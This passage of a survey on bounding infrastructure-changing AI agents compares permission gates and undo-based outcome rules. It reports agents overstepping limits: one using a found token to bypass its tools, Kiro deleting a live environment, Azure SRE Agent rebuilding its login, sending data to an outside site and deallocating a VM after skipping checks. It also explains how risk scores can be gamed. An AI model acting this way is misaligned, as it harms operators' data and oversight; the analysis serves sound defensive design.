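An agent that may delete volumes should not have the credentials to erase them permanently before the window closes, shorten the window or reach the backups. *Your AI wants to nuke your database* recommends that agents use Railway's dedicated connection, with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent also had a designated set of tools and got around them with a token it found on the disk. The 48-hour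 delay is the better protection because it applies to every request that reaches the interface, whichever token the request uses.

### GuardedAct's score

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines reversibility with blast radius in a single number. In the paper's system, GuardedAct, a language model receives a diagnosis of a fault and proposes several repairs. Each repair is one of five types, such as restarting a program or restoring an old configuration. A simulator replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. The blast radius *B* adds up the services that get markedly slower or fail more often, weighted by their traffic and by how long the trouble lasts.

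The system then calculates a "rollback confidence",

RC = 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*),

where *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident and *r* rates how easily an operator can undo this type of repair, from 0 to 1. If RC is at least 0.6, the repair runs without review. Otherwise a person decides.

In 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of fault, Cai and colleagues compared GuardedAct with a language model that acted directly:

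| | Language model alone | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|
| Application recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services that the repair damaged | 25.6% | 5.2% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 35.0% |

Part of the large gain comes from restricting repairs to five types, which alone raised recovery to 78.0% and cut damage to 14.2%.

The formula is a poor boundary for irreversible actions, though. Suppose somebody adds a sixth type that nobody can undo, so that *r* = 0, and the simulator gives it 0.3 of the largest blast radius. Its score is 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, and it runs unreviewed. In general a repair passes if *B*/*B*max is at most 0.4/(1 − *r*):

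| Type of action | *r* | Largest share of *B*max that runs without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be undone (hypothetical) | 0 | 40% |
| Restart a program | 0.10 | 44% |
| Stop traffic to a machine (drain) | 0.20 | 50% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Restore an old configuration | 0.90 | Any |

A permanent action therefore scores nearly the same as a restart. Deleting every backup would get a perfect score of 1 whatever the value of *r*, because no service slows down in the next 60 seconds and so *B* = 0.

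The score also depends on which other repairs are proposed. A restart with a blast radius of 0.5 scores 0.10 if it is the only proposal, so a person reviews it. If the language model also proposes something four times as disruptive, the same restart scores 0.775 and runs without review. The model could therefore, even by accident, get a risky repair approved by listing a more disruptive one beside it.

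Cai and colleagues did not include deletions among their five types, so none of their trials exposed these problems. A safer design would always require approval for an action that nobody can undo, and would use the score to rank only the others.

### Rules for actions that stay irreversible

Engineers cannot make some actions reversible. On a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, nobody can reverse a completed transfer. In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, Yin (2026) studied what the software around an agent can guarantee when the agent moves money on such ledgers.

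Yin proves that seven invariants together ensure "execution fidelity", meaning that in each session either nothing happens or the exact transfer the software displayed happens exactly once. Execution fidelity cannot guarantee that the agent understood the user.

| Danger | Invariants that prevent it |
|---|---|
| A transfer that nobody approved | The software releases the signing key only after it has displayed the exact transfer and received a confirmation. The caller must also hold permission for that kind of transfer. |
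| A transfer that no longer fits the account | The software reads the live balance just before signing, and refuses the transfer if the money is missing. |
| The same transfer twice | The software reports an unconfirmed transfer as uncertain, never as failed. It never reports one as successful either. The agent may retry only after checking that the first attempt had no effect. The receiving program ignores a request that arrives again within 30 seconds. |

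The rule on retries followed a loss on 30 April 2026, when an agent was supposed to exchange 200 units of a dollar-linked currency for bitcoin. The software reported that the exchange had failed, the agent tried again, and both exchanges went through.

The proof assumes that the code is correct, and for a time it wasn't. Some programs sent the confirmation setting as the text "false". Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the software took a refusal as a confirmation.

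Yin tested the full setup on 60 adversarial requests, such as transfers from an empty account, and compared it with the same model and tools without the safeguards.

| Model | Passed without safeguards | Passed with safeguards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% | 71.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 10.0% | 86.7% | 76.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 60.0% | about 3 points |

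Gemini gained little because, even without safeguards, it declined to make a transfer in 46 of the 60 cases. The measured value of a safety layer therefore depends heavily on the model beneath it, and a test with one model could show almost any gain. The comparison is also uneven, because the unprotected models answered only once and never saw the result of an action. Yin has not released the data, so nobody else can check the figures.

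The same rules suit irreversible infrastructure commands, such as erasing a volume before its recovery window closes or destroying an encryption key. The rules are weakest when no person is present, because the software then checks only that the agent is allowed to make transfers. An agent told to send one unit could send ten and still pass the check.

### Losses that no undo repairs

If an agent opens a private data store to the public, an operator can close it again in seconds, but strangers keep whatever they downloaded. An email can be recalled only for a short period after it is sent. A bank can refund a payment, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Operators have to prevent these losses with access proofs or approvals.

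Recovery doesn't undo downtime either. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their reservation data. The RTO limits how long each outage lasts, not how many occur. An agent that causes a three-hour outage every week never exceeds a four-hour RTO, yet in four weeks it uses almost 17 times the monthly error budget of a 99.9% SLO. An envelope based on recovery therefore also needs an error budget.

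Slow corruption can also spread into the backups. Railway's backup schedules keep daily copies for six days, weekly copies for a month and monthly copies for three months. Suppose an agent introduces a bug that stores wrong prices, and somebody notices after ten days. Every daily backup contains the error. The newest clean copy is a weekly one, made up to seven days before the bug appeared, so restoring it discards up to 17 days of orders. If nobody notices for four months, no clean copy remains.

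"Undo for Operators" (Aaron Brown and David Patterson, 2003) addresses the loss of good work with an undo function for the administrators of an email server. The system records what users do. After a mistake, the administrator rewinds the server to an earlier state, repairs the fault and replays the users' recorded actions. Replay can contradict what users have already seen. For example, the repaired server may delete a message as a virus after a user has already read it. The system compensates by explaining the change to the user. The method works for email because users make a few well-defined requests and tolerate small inconsistencies. For a bank or a whole cloud platform, somebody would have to define a compensation for every kind of contradiction.

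Finally, the operator needs a working control plane to undo anything. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how Google Cloud suspended Railway's account by mistake on 19 May 2026. Google restored access at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's first alarm. This reversed the suspension, but the machines remained off and the disks unreachable. The disks were ready at 23:54, and customers could not open Railway's website again until 02:55. A customer whose 48-hour window for cancelling a deletion ended during those hours could not have used the website to cancel it.

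## Should an AI agent be bounded by what it may do or by what results?

Operators can set two kinds of bounds on an AI agent that changes infrastructure. A permission-based bound limits the agent's actions, as in "this agent may restart programs but may not delete them". An outcome-based bound limits the state in which the agent may leave the system, as in "this agent may try any repair, but the system must not end up worse than before". Outcome-based bounds usually depend on being able to undo the agent's changes, because the operator may learn the result only after the agent has acted.

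### A box around the agent

Brooker argues for bounding agents by what they may do. People use agents because they can handle situations that nobody planned for, but that flexibility makes it hard to guarantee that instructions in a prompt will restrain them. Brooker accepts that careful prompting helps an agent succeed more often, but considers it insufficient for safety. He therefore wants a "box", a layer of control outside the agent that always gives the same answer to the same request.

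One of his examples lets an agent issue refunds of less than $500. A simplified version in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, looks like this:

```
permit(principal == Agent::"refunds", action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

If the gateway works correctly and is the agent's only route to the outside world, the rule blocks every refund of $500 or more that the agent attempts. This holds for any model and any input, including text written by an attacker.

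However, the rule doesn't limit the number of refunds, so an agent could issue 1,000 refunds of $499 and pay out $499,000 without breaking it. Brooker's other refund policy does cap the total, because it allows only one refund per order, up to the purchase price. But a refund request may not include the price or the order's earlier refunds, so either the gateway must look them up or the refund program must enforce the policy itself.

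### Amazon's gate for agents' tools

Amazon sells this kind of limit on an agent's actions as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar policies before allowing it (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Security teams can write a policy in ordinary language, and software translates it into Cedar.

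AWS confirms that the gateway follows Cedar's rule of denying any action that no policy permits, so a newly added tool stays blocked until a policy allows it.

The gate also has a trial mode, which AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes. In this mode, the policy engine records whether it would have allowed each call but enforces nothing. Operators can use it to find false refusals before they turn enforcement on. If they forget to turn it on, every call goes through, including those logged as refusals.

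Amazon added its filters for harmful content to these controls in June, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). Such filters mostly estimate whether a text is dangerous, so they can be wrong in a way that a $500 limit can't.

In December 2026 Amazon previewed AWS Greenlight, which turns plain-language instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Greenlight uses automated reasoning and that its enforcement engine runs outside the agent's environment. Amazon also announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). This should help with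 rules meant only for agents, which otherwise have to identify agents by account name.

### The Kiro outage

A gate can't block a harmful action that falls within the permissions an agent needs for its work. Amazon had a disputed case of this in December 2025.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) places the outage in parts of mainland China.

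Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

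According to a copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval. Amazon's own statement lists mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards.

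In both accounts, the role permitted the change. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage. But an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment, so a role that is safe enough for a careful engineer may be too broad for an agent. A narrower role would have prevented this outage, but an agent whose job is to rebuild environments needs permission to delete the old ones.

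### A year of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft reached a similar conclusion after running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year. The agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft describes four failures, none of which involved an attacker.

In one early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of its own control software, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. In another case, it had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test image to a free text-recognition website. It also found a customer's password in a code repository and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it.

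In the fourth failure Microsoft describes, the agent misused a permission it was supposed to have. Its instructions required five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine, which means shutting the machine down and releasing its hardware. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine.

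Microsoft then moved its controls out of the agent's reach. Code the model writes now runs in a separate small virtual machine, which can connect only to approved destinations. Programs inside it receive a placeholder instead of a credential, and a proxy at the boundary exchanges the placeholder for a real credential that works for one operation at one destination. A password left in a file, like the token the PocketOS agent found, can still reach the model, and Microsoft is testing a filter to remove such secrets.

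These measures deal with the first three failures better than the fourth. The agent may currently read without asking, but a person has to approve every change, and the platform blocks deletions. Microsoft calls restriction "only half the answer". It considers the current arrangement safe but too blunt, because a person who approves every action is still operating the system step by step.

The other half of the design is a guard outside the agent that scores each proposed action by the operation, its target and the evidence behind it. An agent could then restart an unresponsive test machine unattended, but it would have to stop if one of five required checks was missing. Microsoft is still building this guard and calls it the least settled part.

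### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, developed the clearest outcome-based bound for infrastructure agents. STRATUS repairs faults in Kubernetes clusters with four agents. One detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. The system measures how bad a state *s* is with a severity score,

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × violations + *w*₃ × lost capacity,

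where violations are breaches of agreed service levels and lost capacity is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

The repair agent works in transactions, which are sequences of commands that the system accepts or reverses as a whole. STRATUS records the state before the first command, *s*(pre), and the state after the last, *s*(post). It keeps, or "commits", the changes if the system has not crashed and

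*μ*(*s*(post)) ≤ *μ*(*s*(pre)).

Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them. The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- No transaction contains more than a fixed number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

They prove by induction that the severity observed between transactions never exceeds *b*, its value when STRATUS detected the fault. At the start, severity equals *b*. Suppose that the severity *μ*(*s*) in some state *s* is at most *b*. If an agent only reads data, the state doesn't change. If a transaction commits, the rule ensures that the new severity is at most *μ*(*s*), and so at most *b*. If a transaction fails, exact undo returns the system to *s*. The bound therefore holds in the next state, and so in all later ones.

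The first assumption rules out changes by anyone else while a transaction runs. The limit of 20 commands plays no part in the inequality and only restricts how long a transaction can get. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these severity scores:

| Repair | Before → during → after | Decision | Severity that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine (a node drain) and rebalance them | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 9 |
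| Stop a program, update it and start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 11 |
| The same with a broken version of the program | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

A rule against any step that made things worse would have stopped the drain at 18. The outcome rule lets the agent go through a worse state to reach a better one, which many repairs require. It also lets the agent try several repairs without knowing in advance which will work.

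### What the severity score misses

The proof covers the states that other agents observe between transactions, but users also experience the states during them. The second repair in the table stops every copy of a program before restarting them, and the rule does not limit severity while they are down. STRATUS may retry a repair up to nine times. If each of the ten attempts took a service offline for five minutes, users would lose 50 minutes, more than a 99.9% SLO permits in a month, and the theorem would still hold. "Delete and recreate the environment" has the same problem, because a comparison of the states before and after could look good even if users waited 13 hours in between.

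A weighted sum also lets a drop in alerts offset a new violation. With weights of 1 for an alert and 5 for a violation, ten alerts and one violation score 15. A repair that leaves two alerts and two violations scores 12, so STRATUS commits it even though it has broken a second service agreement. Raising the weight of a violation increases the number of alerts a repair must clear to offset one, but with any finite weight, clearing enough alerts can still do so.

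If an agent deletes the rule that produces an alert, the score falls although nothing has improved, so STRATUS would commit the deletion. If the agent later restored the rule while the fault persisted, the score would rise and STRATUS would undo the restoration. Chen and colleagues use a separate test to decide when to end a repair, which also checks whether users' requests succeed and whether the system's components are healthy. That test could keep the agent from stopping too early, but it isn't part of the commit rule.

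Deleting every backup or opening a private data store changes none of the three terms. STRATUS prevents such losses by limiting what the agent may do. It rejects any action that has no corresponding undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognise all destructive actions.

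The single-writer assumption is hard to satisfy in a company. A lock can make STRATUS's own agents take turns, but engineers, autoscalers and other companies' agents also make changes. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while STRATUS's agents are only reading. But in a live service, rising traffic or a failed disk can push the severity above *b* without any agent acting. If that happens during a good repair, STRATUS will undo the repair.

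Perfect undo is also an assumption. Kubernetes makes it fairly easy to restore a previously declared configuration, but doing so doesn't empty the queues of a retry storm. Chen and colleagues describe perfect undo as a practical challenge, especially for data inside applications and effects outside the cluster.

### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS in 2025 with models that are now old. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 faults (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, while the next best agent repaired 46.2%. In ITBench, a similar benchmark, it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), while that benchmark's own agent repaired 9.2%.

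Undoing failed attempts accounted for much of the gain in AIOpsLab. The success rate fell to 15.4% when the agent had only one attempt, and was 23.1% when it could retry but the effects of failed attempts remained.

The ITBench result is weaker than it looks. STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting the failing programs, which worked because the injected faults disappeared on restart. A real misconfiguration or broken disk would still be there after a restart.

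*SREGym* (2026) avoids this by building real defects into its systems and checking whether the defects are gone. Its 90 problems include faulty disks, failures with several causes and metastable failures. It also adds "noise", brief disturbances elsewhere that clear up on their own.

| Agent and model | Faults repaired, without noise | Faults repaired, with noise | Diagnosed and repaired, without noise |
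|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% |

Stratus, which can undo its actions and try again, has the highest repair rate without noise. With noise, it falls well behind Claude Code, a general coding agent. Noise gives every agent more false leads. The commit rule may add to the problem, because an unrelated alert at the wrong moment can make a good repair look harmful, but the benchmark didn't test whether it does.

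All the agents did much worse on the 13 problems that resemble nothing in older benchmarks. Without noise, the rate at which Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the problem was 60.8% on problems taken from those benchmarks and 28.2% on the 13 new ones. For Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. In the metastable failures, no agent identified both of the interacting causes. Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap suggests that scores on familiar faults overstate how well an agent will do on unfamiliar ones.

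When their diagnosis was wrong, agents still repaired between 22% and 62% of faults, often by matching a symptom to a familiar remedy or by trying again. An outcome-based bound makes this trial and error less dangerous, whereas a permission-based bound has no effect on it as long as the agent stays within its permissions.

Permission limits needn't make agents less effective. In *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent plans, another can only read the system, and a third can change it, but only with commands from an approved list. In five attempts per task, the agents solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks at least once, including detection and diagnosis tasks as well as repairs. The best earlier system had solved 41.9%. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, but their design also changes how agents store and summarise information, so the comparison doesn't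 isolate the cause.

### A separate limit for each risk

Setting a separate limit on each kind of harm avoids the trade-offs in a weighted sum. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* estimates three risks for each proposed repair: the share of services it would disturb, the chance that undoing it would fail, and how much five prediction models disagree about the result. A repair that exceeds any one limit can't run, however low its other two risks are.

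For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, so a score based only on the chance of success would rate them equally. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

When a payment service in the study had a network fault, the usual remedy was to restart the service. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. The system chose instead to drain the service's connections, which met all three limits, and the fault was gone in 52 seconds.

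The researchers tested the method on a ticket-booking application with 41 services. They counted a repair as false if it failed or made things worse:

| Method | False repairs | Decisions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a risk check | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed list of remedies | 18.3% | 0% |
| The three risks merged into one number | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Three separate limits | 11.2% | 36.5% |

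Some of the improvement comes from passing more decisions to people. When the researchers adjusted several methods to pass about 34% of decisions to people, the method with separate limits still had the lowest rate of false repairs, at 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others.

The method also lets an operator set a maximum rate of false repairs, which the researchers call a hard requirement. But the measured rate exceeded the maximum in several settings. It was 11.2% with a maximum of 10%, and 7.8% with a maximum of 5%. The researchers say their argument is not a formal guarantee, since it assumes that past data covers every situation the agent will meet. The agent chose among only 12 predefined repairs, and the method doesn't yet handle repairs with parameters, such as scaling to a particular number of copies.

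### Layers in a large network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that combines both kinds of bound in a major cloud provider's production network. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group.

Each agent has its own identity and may work only on certain devices. The system classifies the agent's actions by risk, and limits how often it may act and how many devices it may affect at once. Before a repair, software works out which services would suffer if the repair failed, whether enough redundancy remains to lose the device, and whether other work in progress would add to the damage. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the repair and calls a person. After a repair, the system checks the device's health, monitors it for a set period, and restores the saved configuration if the repair hasn't worked.

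An agent's results also determine what it may do. It starts by suggesting actions to people, and may later act with their approval, then with a review afterwards, and eventually alone. For each type of incident, it moves up a level only after sustained good results, and moves down automatically if failures become too frequent. This resembles an error budget for the agent's decisions, except that the agent can lose autonomy for one type of incident and keep it for others.

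Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human intervention, takes unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and has caused no customer-visible harm. The paper doesn't give the number of repairs the agents carried out, so the last claim is hard to judge.

Microsoft's SRE Agent, by contrast, needs a person's approval for every change. Network repairs are probably easier to automate, because they follow written procedures for known types of device and the network has spare paths by design. The SRE Agent has to work on whatever its customers have built.

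### Comparing and combining the bounds

| What an envelope needs | Permission-based bound, as in AgentCore | Outcome-based bound, as in STRATUS |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable variables with known limits | The contents of each request, with limits that an operator sets in advance | Alerts, violations and lost machines, with the level before the repair as the limit |
| A forecast | None | None, because STRATUS acts first and then measures |
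| A fallback | Refusal, which leaves the system as it was, even if it was broken | Undo, for actions that have one |
| An unavoidable check | Strong if the gateway is the only route | Runs after the action and covers only changes made by STRATUS's own agents |

In its basic form, neither bound includes a forecast, but Malik's redundancy check, the three risk estimates and Amazon's capacity floor each add one.

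The two bounds work best in sequence. Suppose an agent proposes to drain a faulty machine. A policy gate can confirm that the agent may drain machines in this cell and that enough capacity would remain. The agent then drains the machine under a time limit, which caps the damage during the transaction. Software outside the agent monitors the result for an hour and reverses the drain if users are worse off. Irreversible actions need a person's approval before entering this sequence.

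Delta Air Lines has built a simpler combination for its own agents, according to MarketBeat. Its gateway can cut off an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Humans still supervise the agents, and cutting one off doesn't undo changes it has already made.

An outcome-based bound also needs permission rules to protect its measurements and the agent's ability to undo changes. An agent that can't edit alert rules can't lower its severity score by deleting them, and an agent that can't reach the saved configurations can't damage the copies it needs to undo its changes. Malik's design is weaker here because the agent that plans a repair also writes the criteria for judging whether the repair worked. Separate health checks reduce this risk, but the criteria would be more trustworthy if they came from people or fixed code.

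Each of these controls has to cover every route to the same effect. Microsoft found that when one tool blocked an action, its agent could still carry it out through another channel that bypassed the check. It also found that an outside tool could start doing more after Microsoft had approved it, and that the protocol connecting the tool to the agent could not detect the change.
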